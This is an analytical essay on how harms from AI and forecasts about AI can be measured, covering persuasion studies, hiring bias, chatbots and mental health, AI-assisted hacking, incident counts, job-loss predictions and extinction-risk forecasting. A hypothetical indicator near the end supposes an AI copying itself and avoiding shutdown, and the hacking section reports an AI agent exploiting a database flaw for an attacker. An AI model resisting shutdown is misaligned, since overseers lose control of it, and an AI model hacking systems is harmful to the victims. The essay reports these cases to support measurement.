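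The eight-week secret campaign moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point (0.034 standard deviations), and the single open conversation moved it by 21 points (0.36 standard deviations). If the groups were equal in size, the 95% confidence interval for the secret campaign would run from about −0.05 to +0.12 standard deviations, before any adjustment for people's earlier views. The secret campaign may therefore have had no effect, and its effect was probably at most a third of the open conversation's. But this result covers only one policy and one chatbot, and a chatbot might have more chances to persuade people covertly on a subject they bring up every day.

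The 21 points probably won't last either. When Hackenburg's team contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. If the 21 points faded at the same rate, about 3 would be left.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla argue that experiments like Hackenburg's overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into a debate. A campaign can still start one by text, though voters can ignore it. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, published days before the American midterms, describes campaigns that use AI to text with voters, sometimes to persuade them.

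Nobody knows how often AI changes political opinions outside experiments. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that if campaigns and intelligence agencies had superhuman persuaders, the results should be visible by now, and he finds no sign of them. This is decent evidence that AI hasn't swung opinion on a large scale, but weaker evidence against smaller effects. If one voter in 20 had a 14-minute argument with an AI and each kept the 1.9-point shift, average opinion would move by about a tenth of a point, which no poll could detect.

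### Biased decisions

Job applicants almost never know why they were rejected, so complaints are a poor way to measure bias. Researchers instead use audit studies, in which they make many copies of an application, change only the details that suggest the applicant's sex or race, and compare the results.

For *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 361,000 CVs for entry-level jobs. They assigned the candidates' apparent sex and race at random. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar qualifications, and gave Black men lower scores. At a given cut-off score, the differences would change a candidate's chance of getting the job by about one to three percentage points.

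This is about as strong as causal evidence gets, because only the assigned identity differed systematically. But the tests measure how the models respond to a researcher's instructions. Employers may use other models, write other instructions or ignore the scores, and no public register records what each employer does. The five models are also old. The size of the bias in these tests is therefore much better known than the number of people who have missed out on a job because of such bias.

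The harm also depends on what the AI replaced. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent out more than 80,000 fictitious applications and found that companies were about two percentage points less likely to contact applicants with distinctively Black names. The two studies measure different outcomes, so the comparison is rough, but the AI's bias doesn't look obviously larger than employers' existing bias. An AI could still do more damage, because one popular model might apply the same bias at thousands of companies.

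Having a person make the final decision, as employers often say they do, may not protect much against bias. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues had 528 people choose between candidates with advice from a simulated AI. Without advice, participants chose candidates of different races at about equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, they followed its advice up to 90% of the time.

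A single company would struggle to find a bias of this size in its own records. If it shortlists 20% of one group and 18% of another, it needs about 6,000 applicants from each group to have a good chance of telling the gap from luck. Real applicants also differ in more than their names, which is why fictitious ones are useful. A better test of present harm would be to send matched applications to employers known to screen with AI and to similar employers that don't.

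### Chatbots and mental health

In the lawsuits against OpenAI, a chat log may be strong evidence about why a particular person died by suicide, but it can't show whether chatbots cause more deaths than they prevent.

The companies hold the best figures on frequency. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.15% of users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With about 800 million weekly users at the time, those shares come to roughly 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

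Percentages this small are very sensitive to error. If the method wrongly flagged one user in a thousand, false alarms would make up 0.10 of the 0.15 percentage points, or two thirds of the 1.2 million users. The method could also miss people who only hint at what they are thinking. Even if the figures are exactly right, they count users in distress, many of whom were presumably in distress before they opened the app.

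A count of suicides among chatbot users shows an increase only if it exceeds the number expected without the chatbot. The World Health Organization estimated that 727,000 people worldwide died by suicide in 2021, about nine for every 100,000 people. If ChatGPT's 800 million users resembled the rest of the world, more than 70,000 of them would die by suicide in a year even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. A 1% increase would mean over 700 more deaths, far more than the lawsuits describe, but national statistics wouldn't show a change that small in either direction.

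An experiment can't settle this, because reliably detecting even a 10% rise would require about 18 million people in each of two groups for a year. Loneliness is common, so it is more practical to study.

Gallup's study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries is the largest recent source on young people. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but the researchers say they can't tell whether loneliness leads people to AI, AI affects their social lives, or something else explains both. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so few could have had only chatbots for company.

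Even the 33% depends on what counts as companionship. Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025) reports that four in five Britons aged 18 to 24 have interacted with an AI companion, but this includes people who tried one once. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) found that 27% of American adults who use the internet have social interactions with chatbots. Shimabukuro (2026) warns that this doesn't mean 27% have AI companions, but adds that people may also under-report. When Stanford researchers collected chat logs from users of Character.AI, a service whose chatbots play characters, fewer than 12% named companionship as their main reason for using it, but users sought emotional or social support in more than 80% of the donated conversations.

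Following the same people over time gives better evidence of cause. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) tracked more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. According to *do ai companions make loneliness worse?*, a review Moen (2026) wrote for the maker of an app, people who used social chatbots more later became lonelier, and lonelier people later used chatbots more. In short experiments, by contrast, a session with a companion chatbot eased loneliness about as much as talking to a person.

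Both findings could be right, since talking to a chatbot could ease loneliness at first and worsen it later. But The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) went too far with a headline that said talking to a chatbot "will just make you lonelier". Knowing that chatbot use came before the loneliness rules out some explanations, but not all. A man whose marriage is slowly failing might turn to a chatbot in March and feel lonelier in September, and the chatbot need not be the reason. The researchers tracked major life events to reduce this problem, but no list of events covers everything.

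National trends are even weaker evidence. YouGov found that loneliness in Australia fell from 39% in September 2025 to 29% in May 2026, while Australians' use of chatbots became more personal. Few people would credit chatbots with the drop, and a rise would have been equally weak evidence that they cause loneliness.

Random assignment helps only if it applies to the factor in dispute. OpenAI and MIT followed nearly 1,000 people for four weeks and found that the heaviest users of ChatGPT reported more loneliness and emotional dependence, according to RTTNews' *Teens Feel More Comfortable Talking To AI Than Talking To Real People*. The researchers randomly assigned participants to different kinds of conversation but let them choose how long to spend on them, so the comparison between heavy and light users is open to the same objection as Gallup's. A more useful trial would recruit people who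 already use companion apps and have a random half of them stop for a few months.

### Hacking and fraud

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but it gave no count. The attackers use agentic frameworks, programs that let an AI model search for ways into a network and try each one it finds. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that a framework called Artex is getting the most attention.

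The claim is credible but hard to check. On 3 November the agency's head had warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that software makers were finding many more weaknesses at that point, but experts hadn't yet seen a matching rise in attackers exploiting them. Perhaps the evidence emerged between that warning and the claim. Or perhaps AI-assisted attacks had replaced other kinds, so their number rose without increasing the total.

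Investigators can sometimes show that an AI did the hacking. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) describes an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The hacker chose the target and asked an AI agent to find a way in, and 90 minutes later the agent had found and exploited a flaw in a database.

The signs are often less clear. Today's frameworks are "noisy": they try so many things so quickly that defenders can easily spot them. A hacker who asks a chatbot for advice and then types the commands by hand leaves no such trail. A count based on what defenders notice would therefore miss careful users of AI, and it could include fast, automated attacks that involve no AI model. Analysts told CyberScoop that hackers increasingly build new software for each attack, which makes it harder to identify them by their tools.

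Proving that an attacker used AI doesn't prove that AI caused the break-in. The NCSC says that none of the weaknesses are new and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. Some of these victims would have been hacked later without AI. AI mostly makes attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper, so its effect should appear as more attacks on targets that weren't previously worth a criminal's time. Comparing the total number of attacks on small organisations before and after September might measure that increase, which counting only AI-assisted attacks doesn't do.

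Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October 2026, against fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is about 52 a day compared with fewer than seven, nearly an eightfold rise. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the figures include breaches of every kind. A single break-in at a supplier could also produce dozens of reports if each of its customers has to file one. The rise is still too large to dismiss, and AI is a plausible cause because attackers in several countries began using the same cheap tools that autumn, but the share due to AI is unknown.

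Official statistics usually classify cyber attacks by who carried them out or how serious they were. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the NCSC managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure in the year to May 2026 and linked about 75% of them to states. An attack by a Russian team would count the same way in that figure whether or not the team used an AI agent.

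### What incident databases count

Several organisations try to record everything that goes wrong with AI. The best known, the AI Incident Database, accepts reports from the public and defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. This definition is deliberately broad, so an entry shows that somebody has reported a harm and connected it to AI, but doesn't prove the connection.

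The entries also differ enormously in scale. One covers the Dutch tax authority's false accusations of fraud against thousands of families, while another may cover a single bad answer from a chatbot. The number of entries therefore doesn't measure the amount of harm.

Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found 233 incidents in the database for 2024, 56% more than the year before. AI may have done more harm that year, but most entries start with a news report, so the total also depends on what journalists cover. Suppose 10,000 incidents happen every year and the press reports 1.5% of them, or 150. If editors become more interested and the share rises to 2.3%, the database gains 80 entries even though the number of incidents hasn't changed. A prominent lawsuit can have this effect, because reporters look for similar cases, lawyers look for clients, and people recognise something that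 happened to them. The count may also fall while losses grow, for example if voice-cloning scams become so routine that few newspapers report them.

More people were also using AI. ChatGPT grew from about 100 million weekly users in November 2023 to 300 million in December 2024, so harm per user could have fallen while the number of incidents rose. Calculating risk requires both the number of incidents and the number of people or uses among which they happened. Sometimes only the number of users is known. Autonomy reports that English-language companion apps have 68 million monthly users, but nobody knows how many of those users come to harm.

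Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) handled 204 "nationally significant" attacks in the year to August 2025, up 129% from 89 the year before, according to Security on Screen's *UK experiencing four ‘nationally significant’ cyber attacks every week*. The attack rate varies widely depending on which denominator the 204 is divided by.

| Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|
| 52 weeks | about four a week |
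| The 429 incidents the NCSC handled | 48% of incidents |
| About 8,000 British businesses with 250 or more staff | one for every 39 |
| About 5.5 million British businesses of all sizes | one for every 27,000 |

The 48% figure is useful for asking whether attacks are getting worse. Out-Law News' *UK cyber watchdog sounds preparation warning after sharp rise in significant attacks* notes that the NCSC received the same number of calls for support in both years, so the share of serious incidents rose from about 21% to 48%. Either attacks became more serious or the agency became more willing to classify them as serious. But a company can't use the 48% to estimate its own risk. For a large retailer, one in 39 is closer, though still too high, because some of the victims were public bodies. A corner shop is extremely unlikely to suffer a nationally significant attack, so even one in 27,000 overstates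 that risk, while greatly understating the shop's risk of an ordinary attack.

None of these is a rate of harm from AI, which would require knowing what share of the 204 attacks depended on AI. If the share was 5%, AI accounts for about ten attacks, and if it was half, about 100. Regulators could narrow that range cheaply by adding a question to the form companies use to report breaches, asking whether investigators found an AI tool or its logs, or only suspected that one was used.

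## How have earlier predictions about AI turned out?

Several famous predictions about AI are now old enough to check. People who predicted that AI would take jobs mostly expected it too soon, while sceptics and professional forecasters underestimated what AI would be able to do.

### The 47%

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of American workers were in occupations at high risk of automation. They didn't estimate how many jobs employers would automate, though many readers took the figure for a forecast of job losses. Frey and Osborne worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to label 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. They then trained a statistical model on those labels and used it to score 702 occupations, based on how much creativity, social skill and dexterity each one needs. Occupations that scored above 70% counted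 as high risk. Frey and Osborne thought computers might be able to do the work in these occupations in "perhaps a decade or two", which means between 2023 and 2033.

Critics have misread the number too. *Oops* (2022), from ITIF, a Washington think tank that is generally optimistic about technology, said the predicted job losses hadn't happened. But it described the study as estimating that 47% of jobs "would likely be eliminated" within 20 years, and it came out only nine years after the study. The misreading may also have affected policy. One of the architects of Finland's basic income trial in 2017 and 2018 cited the study, according to the New Statesman, and supporters argued that such a dramatic change in the labour market needed an equally radical response.

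American employment has grown by around 20 million since 2013, so the 47% is failing badly as a forecast of lost jobs. It is harder to judge as a measure of risk, but one test is whether occupations with high scores shrank relative to the others. *Behind the headline number* tried this for 2013 to 2018 and found that the scores added nothing to an older method based on how routine the work is. Some of the model's scores also contradicted the labels it had learned from. American Action Forum's *Understanding job loss predictions from artificial intelligence* points out that Frey and Osborne's group had labelled restaurant servers as not automatable, but the model gave them a 94% chance of automation. In 2018 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, put only 10% of American jobs at high risk, so even when the 47% is correctly read as a measure of risk, it depended heavily on the method.

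Frey and Osborne returned to the subject in 2023. The Oxford Martin School's *Generative AI can potentially disrupt labour markets* summarises their new view: chatbots had widened the scope for automation, but firms would mostly keep a person involved because the models make things up. Meyer (2023) gave their conclusion in the headline *'Generative AI is not yet an automation technology'*. This claim is less testable than the original "decade or two" because "yet" gives no date.

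"The Future of Employment" (2013) describes a sceptical forecast that went wrong. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of something computers would struggle with, because it was hard to imagine anyone discovering the rules a driver follows. Six years later Google announced that it had cars driving themselves. Levy and Murnane were right that nobody would write down all the rules, but engineers found ways for the cars to learn much of what they needed from data. They were wrong about the technology, although 22 years after their forecast people still do most paid driving.

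### Radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton made the opposite mistake. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, he said people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than them within five years. Inside Story quotes a longer version in which he added, "It might be ten years". Some retellings leave that out, which makes the prediction look as though it failed in 2021, but the ten years ran out in late 2026.

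Radiologists' average salary was $571,000 in 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026). CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects radiology employment to grow 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations.

The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. The prediction was about reading images, and it is hard to grade because Hinton didn't name a type of scan or a test. AI is useful for the work. The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025) describes a radiologist at the Mayo Clinic whose AI tool saves her 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image. But the advice to stop training radiologists also depended on the assumptions that reading images is most of their job and that demand for scans wouldn't grow. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident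 AI prediction failed* reports that Hinton has since admitted he focused too narrowly on image analysis and got the speed wrong, though he thinks the direction was right.

Following the advice would have done harm. American radiologists train for at least five years after medical school, so if hospitals had stopped taking trainees in 2016, almost no new radiologists would have qualified from about 2021, while an ageing population needed more scans.

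Radiology is only one occupation, and people retell the story because the prediction failed. Radiologists have licences, legal responsibility for their diagnoses and a growing number of patients. Call centre workers have none of these, so the radiologists' case is weak evidence about what will happen to them.

### Goldman Sachs and the missing layoffs

In March 2023 economists at Goldman Sachs estimated that generative AI could expose the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs worldwide to automation. Many headlines reported that AI would replace those jobs, a mistake they had also made with the 47% figure. The bank's estimates of displacement have been much smaller.

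| Date | Goldman's estimate for the United States | When it expected the effects |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 6–7% of workers displaced, within a range of 3–14% | If AI is widely adopted |
| October 2025 | "Jobless growth", with scepticism about very high unemployment | Perhaps not fully apparent until a recession |
| June 2026 | Just over 9%, or about 15 million workers | Over ten years |
| October 2026 | Up to 9% | Mostly when the economy slows |
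| November 2026 | No new total | Larger effects after one more year |

The estimate rose because Joseph Briggs changed his method, not because the bank had seen more layoffs. PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs* (2026) reports that his earlier figure came from the number of people unemployed, while the new one tracks the flow of workers out of their jobs. The new method assumes that each 1% gain in productivity from technology raises the rate of job destruction by 0.5% to 0.6% over the next two years. Multiplying the top of that range by the 15% productivity gain that Goldman expects from AI gives 9%, which is probably where the number comes from. If AI raised productivity by only 5%, the same calculation would give 3%.

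The figure is also less dramatic than PYMNTS's headline. Briggs expects most displaced workers to find a new job within a year. If 1.5 million people lose their jobs each year and take a year to find another, they would add about 0.9 percentage points to the unemployment rate, which fits his estimate of less than one point at the peak.

In November 2026 Goldman's economists wrote that the year had begun with fears of an AI-driven layoff wave, but that layoffs had stayed historically low. They expect another year of low hiring and low firing before AI has a larger impact. In October 2025 the bank had forecast modest job growth alongside strong growth in output, which is close to what happened. The headline on Lichtenberg's report, that Goldman thinks the wave is "just delayed", wrongly makes it sound as though the bank had expected the wave sooner.

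The expectation of a delay is based on past job losses. Briggs found that the share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, held steady while the economy grew, then fell in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 and never recovered. Lichtenberg found that in 25 occupations disrupted by earlier technologies, employment fell by an extra 4% over five years for each percentage point that national unemployment rose.

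This pattern is plausible, but it makes the forecast hard to disprove. A calm labour market fits the forecast as long as there is no recession, and in a recession people lose their jobs with or without AI. A fair test would be whether occupations exposed to AI lose more jobs than others in the next downturn and then fail to recover. Goldman doesn't forecast a recession in 2027, so the test may be some way off. The political writer Richard Hanania explains the calm differently. He says managers like having people to boss around and don't want to feel like villains for firing them. A recession would test that explanation too, because it would give managers an excuse to fire people.

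### When is it honest to move a date?

A forecaster can honestly give a later date every year. Suppose she thinks AI has a 6.7% chance of causing mass layoffs in any given year, if it hasn't already. She should say that mass layoffs will probably happen within ten years, and if none happen this year, she should say the same next year. Her forecast can still turn out badly, because it gives only a 50% chance of ten years without mass layoffs and about a 13% chance of thirty. If someone is 90% sure of mass layoffs within five years and none happen, that forecast has done badly, and repeating it doesn't change that.

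Telling honest updating from evasion requires more than the predicted date. The probability a forecaster gives for a fixed deadline, such as 2035, is more informative. It should fall after calm years and rise after alarming evidence, and a forecaster whose probability never falls isn't learning much from events. It also matters whether the forecaster would have accepted the reason for the change as relevant beforehand.

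To his credit, Hinton said what he had got wrong, but his claim to have been "right about the direction" has no deadline, so that part can no longer fail. Goldman publishes its assumptions and range, but its forecast refers to "subsequent years" without giving an end date. Amodei's shift from warning of mass unemployment to discussing the Jevons paradox is harder to assess because he never attached a probability to the original warning.

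### The Persuasion Tournament

The best record of forecasts about AI and extinction comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Some of its 169 participants were superforecasters, generalists who had been highly accurate in past tournaments. The others were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology and other areas of risk.

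*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the tournament's four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in groups with the same type of participant, then joined mixed groups and forecast again. In the last stage, they read another team's arguments before giving a final number. Participants could win prizes for persuasive explanations as well as for accuracy. The organisers used reciprocal scoring for questions about dates after 2030.

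Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians.

| What AI would cause | 88 superforecasters | 29–30 AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Death of more than 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

*"Extinction" here includes a fall in the human population to below 5,000.*

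After four months of argument, the two groups' estimates of the probability of extinction by 2100 still differed by a factor of about eight. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

Both medians may be unreliable. The experts were a small, atypical sample. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* noted that 42% of experts in the tournament had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters, and that 51% of experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. People who don't take the subject seriously are also unlikely to spend four months on it. The superforecasters had earned their reputation on questions about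 politics and economics that resolved within about two years, so it wasn't clear that their skill would extend to AI or to 2100.

How the question is asked may matter more than either problem. In a separate survey of the public by the institute, people gave estimates about a million times lower when asked for odds, such as one in a thousand, than when asked for percentages. An employee of the institute expected experts and superforecasters to be less affected, which seems likely, but even a much smaller effect could be as large as the gap between the two groups' estimates.

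### How the short questions turned out

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Four of those 38 were about what AI could do, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the two groups' probabilities with the outcomes.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
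| AI's score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI reaches gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. On each of the four questions, the experts had given the actual outcome two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters had. Because rapid progress in language models lay behind all four surprises, it is safer to treat them as one or two results that favour the experts by perhaps three to one. Multiplying the four ratios would give about 65 to one, but that would be right only if the surprises were independent.

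The experts may have forecast AI better because they expected faster progress in every technology, not because they understood AI better. They were less accurate than the superforecasters on two other technologies. For hydrogen made with renewable electricity, the experts' median forecast of the 2024 cost was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the real cost was $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be capturing from the air, and the experts overestimated it by more.

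Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters easily beat a sample of the educated public, but they didn't beat a rule that assumed nothing would change or one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of many people's forecasts greatly improved accuracy, but not enough to beat the rule that extended the trend.

By 2025, forecasters had largely caught up with progress on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of 421 people, three quarters of whom gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to something extremely bad, such as extinction. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. They were also close on most other benchmarks, but they expected 62% on a test of hacking skills and the result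 was 82%.

The same people predicted events outside the laboratory less accurately. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the companies reached $30.4 billion. They also overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, when only about 0.6% did. These people were deeply worried about AI, but neither mistake fits the idea that worried people exaggerate everything about it.

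### The moving dates of *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project, a small research group, is best known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within three years. In one of its two endings, people slow AI development in time. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but the dates by which they gave it a 50% chance were later.

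Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, and his colleague Eli Lifland have kept unusually good records of their forecasts. The medians below come from the project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, except for the last row, which comes from its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In recent years both men have used AGI to mean AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all intellectual work.

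| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Forecasters have moved their predicted dates both closer and further away, and have usually explained why. In July 2022, for instance, Lifland moved his median date ten years closer after he and other forecasters had "badly underestimated" progress on MATH and MMLU, two of the benchmarks that later surprised participants in a forecasting tournament.

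Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They estimated that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% of the scenario's pace, later revised to about 75%. For example, the scenario predicted that AI would score 85% on a test of fixing software bugs by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly above their forecast. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put the pace at 70% to 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Self-grading is less convincing than independent grading, but the spreadsheet is public, so anyone can check it.

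On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply shortened their timelines in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

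Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI. They inferred that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They said the model had been wrong and listed possible explanations without settling on one.

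This looks like honest updating, since they named the new evidence and their old forecasts can still be scored. But it gives less reason to trust the dates themselves. METR wouldn't have been surprised by any figure between 1.3 and 3 for Anthropic's overall speed-up, and a figure at the lower end would give much less reason to shorten the timelines. The group was too optimistic about the speed of progress in 2025 and too pessimistic in August 2026, so it could easily be wrong again.

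The forecast will have done badly if no company has anything like a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. A miss could be excused, though, because the forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", and the forecasters are campaigning for one. They should say now how large a slowdown would mean the forecast no longer applies.

Anthropic's prediction of AGI by early 2027 can be checked even sooner. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* expects the prediction to be clearly false by mid-2027, but says it is unclear how likely Anthropic thought it was. Some of the company's wording, such as "we expect", implies a chance above 50%.

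### Predictions of catastrophe

Very few dated predictions of AI catastrophe have reached their deadlines. People who warn of extinction tend to give either no date, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, or one still in the future. Colbourn's bet runs to the end of 2027, Yudkowsky's bet with Caplan to 2030, and Hubinger's ten-year period to 2036. In November 2020 Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that the "point of no return" would come by 2030, but that point could pass while everyone is still alive and without anyone being sure it had passed.

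Journalists have reported extinction predictions that nobody made. The AI Futures Project complains about an *Inc* headline which said that an expert had "predicted AI would end humanity in 2027" and was now changing the date. The *Guardian* reported that a leading expert had delayed the timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity". If humanity survives past 2027, somebody will probably cite the group's *AI 2027* as a failed prediction of extinction. It would be fair to judge the group on its forecasts about AI research, but not on an extinction date it never gave.

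People who worry that AI could cause human extinction have almost no track record on extinction itself. Having expected AI to improve quickly doesn't entitle them to credit for being right about catastrophe, and sceptics can't point to a series of failed predictions of extinction.

### How much is a good short-term record worth?

The most direct evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which compared participants' accuracy on the 38 short-term questions with their estimates of various long-term risks and found correlations close to zero. The most accurate quarter of participants were not consistently more or less worried than the least accurate quarter. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 also scored about the same as those who expected it later.

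Skill at short-term questions may still help with long-term ones. Thirty-eight questions measure a person's accuracy only roughly, and many of them weren't about AI, so a modest link could exist without being detected. But there is good reason to expect the link to be weak, because a forecaster can do well on next year's benchmark scores by extending past trends, and there is no such trend to extend for extinction. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had warned before the tournament began that feedback in this field is slow and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

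People who extend trend lines had long expected AI to overtake the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027, as Alexander (2026) recalls in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, and they look likely to be about right. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models still couldn't compete with the best people, but a year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) said they were close. Professionals and the best bots nearly tied on Metaculus in summer 2026, though four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, as Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. A team of all 274 bots lost by 12 points a question. AI forecasters may also produce long records more quickly than people can.

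Nobody knows how well a bot that is excellent at forecasting the next few months would do over 50 years, and the same is true of superforecasters. Bots would be easier to test over long periods, at least in principle, because researchers could train a model only on text from before 2006, ask it for 20-year forecasts and mark them immediately. That model would, however, have much less text to learn from than today's models.

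For now, the tournament's results justify a modest shift towards the AI experts. A reader who trusted both groups equally in 2022 might have averaged their estimates and put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 1.7%. If the reader treats the AI questions as three-to-one evidence for the experts, and assumes that the experts' advantage applies fully to extinction forecasts, the estimate rises to 2.3%. If the advantage applies only partly, the estimate should rise less.

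The results are more useful for judging how capable AI will become, which is the part of the argument they bear on. In a follow-up survey, superforecasters put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 0.225%, but at 1% if AGI arrived by 2070. The experts' estimate rose from 2% to 6% under the same condition. AGI by 2070 seems much more likely now than it did in 2022, so the superforecasters' own answers imply a risk closer to 1%, whether or not they were right to disagree with the experts. The experts' estimate would still be six times higher. Most of the remaining disagreement is about whether people could control such a system and what it would do if they couldn't. The four AI questions that have resolved didn't test this, because they were all about test scores and a mathematics competition.

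## How can distant claims be given nearer tests?

People can learn something about a forecast for 2100 before 2100. A forecaster can pick an indicator, which is a nearer, observable event, and say now how much each possible result should change her estimate of the distant event. This works for claims about both jobs and extinction. The hard part is finding indicators that are near enough to be useful and would still change anyone's mind.

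### How far should an indicator move a forecast?

Call the distant event U and the indicator C. Any consistent set of probabilities must satisfy this identity:

P(U) = P(U|C) × P(C) + P(U|not C) × P(not C)

P(U|C) is the probability of U if C happens, and P(U|not C) is its probability if C doesn't. The forecaster's estimate of U today is the average of these two probabilities, weighted by how likely she thinks C is to happen or not.

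Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, illustrate this with an imaginary forecaster called Alice. She gives a 20% chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. She also gives a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will show it can copy itself and avoid being shut down, which would raise her estimate of catastrophe to 28%. It follows that if AI shows no such ability by 2030, her estimate must fall to (20% − 35% × 28%) / 65%, or 15.7%.

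A yes raises Alice's estimate by 8 points, and a no lowers it by 4.3. People often forget that a no should change their estimate too. Someone who says that a dramatic incident would make her far more worried, but that several quiet years wouldn't make her any less worried, is being inconsistent unless she already thought the incident very unlikely.

The identity also limits how much an indicator can raise a sceptic's estimate, because P(U|C) can't be higher than P(U) divided by P(C). If she puts extinction at 0.1% and gives the indicator a 10% chance of occurring, then seeing it occur can't raise her estimate above 1%. An event could raise it much further only if she thinks that event almost certainly won't happen.

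### Looking for better indicators

The most systematic search for indicators of extinction risk is by McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*. A conditional tree is a diagram in which each branch is an event that may or may not happen, with a new probability of U at the end of every path. Here U was the human population falling below 5,000 before 2100, with AI a proximate cause. The work went as follows:

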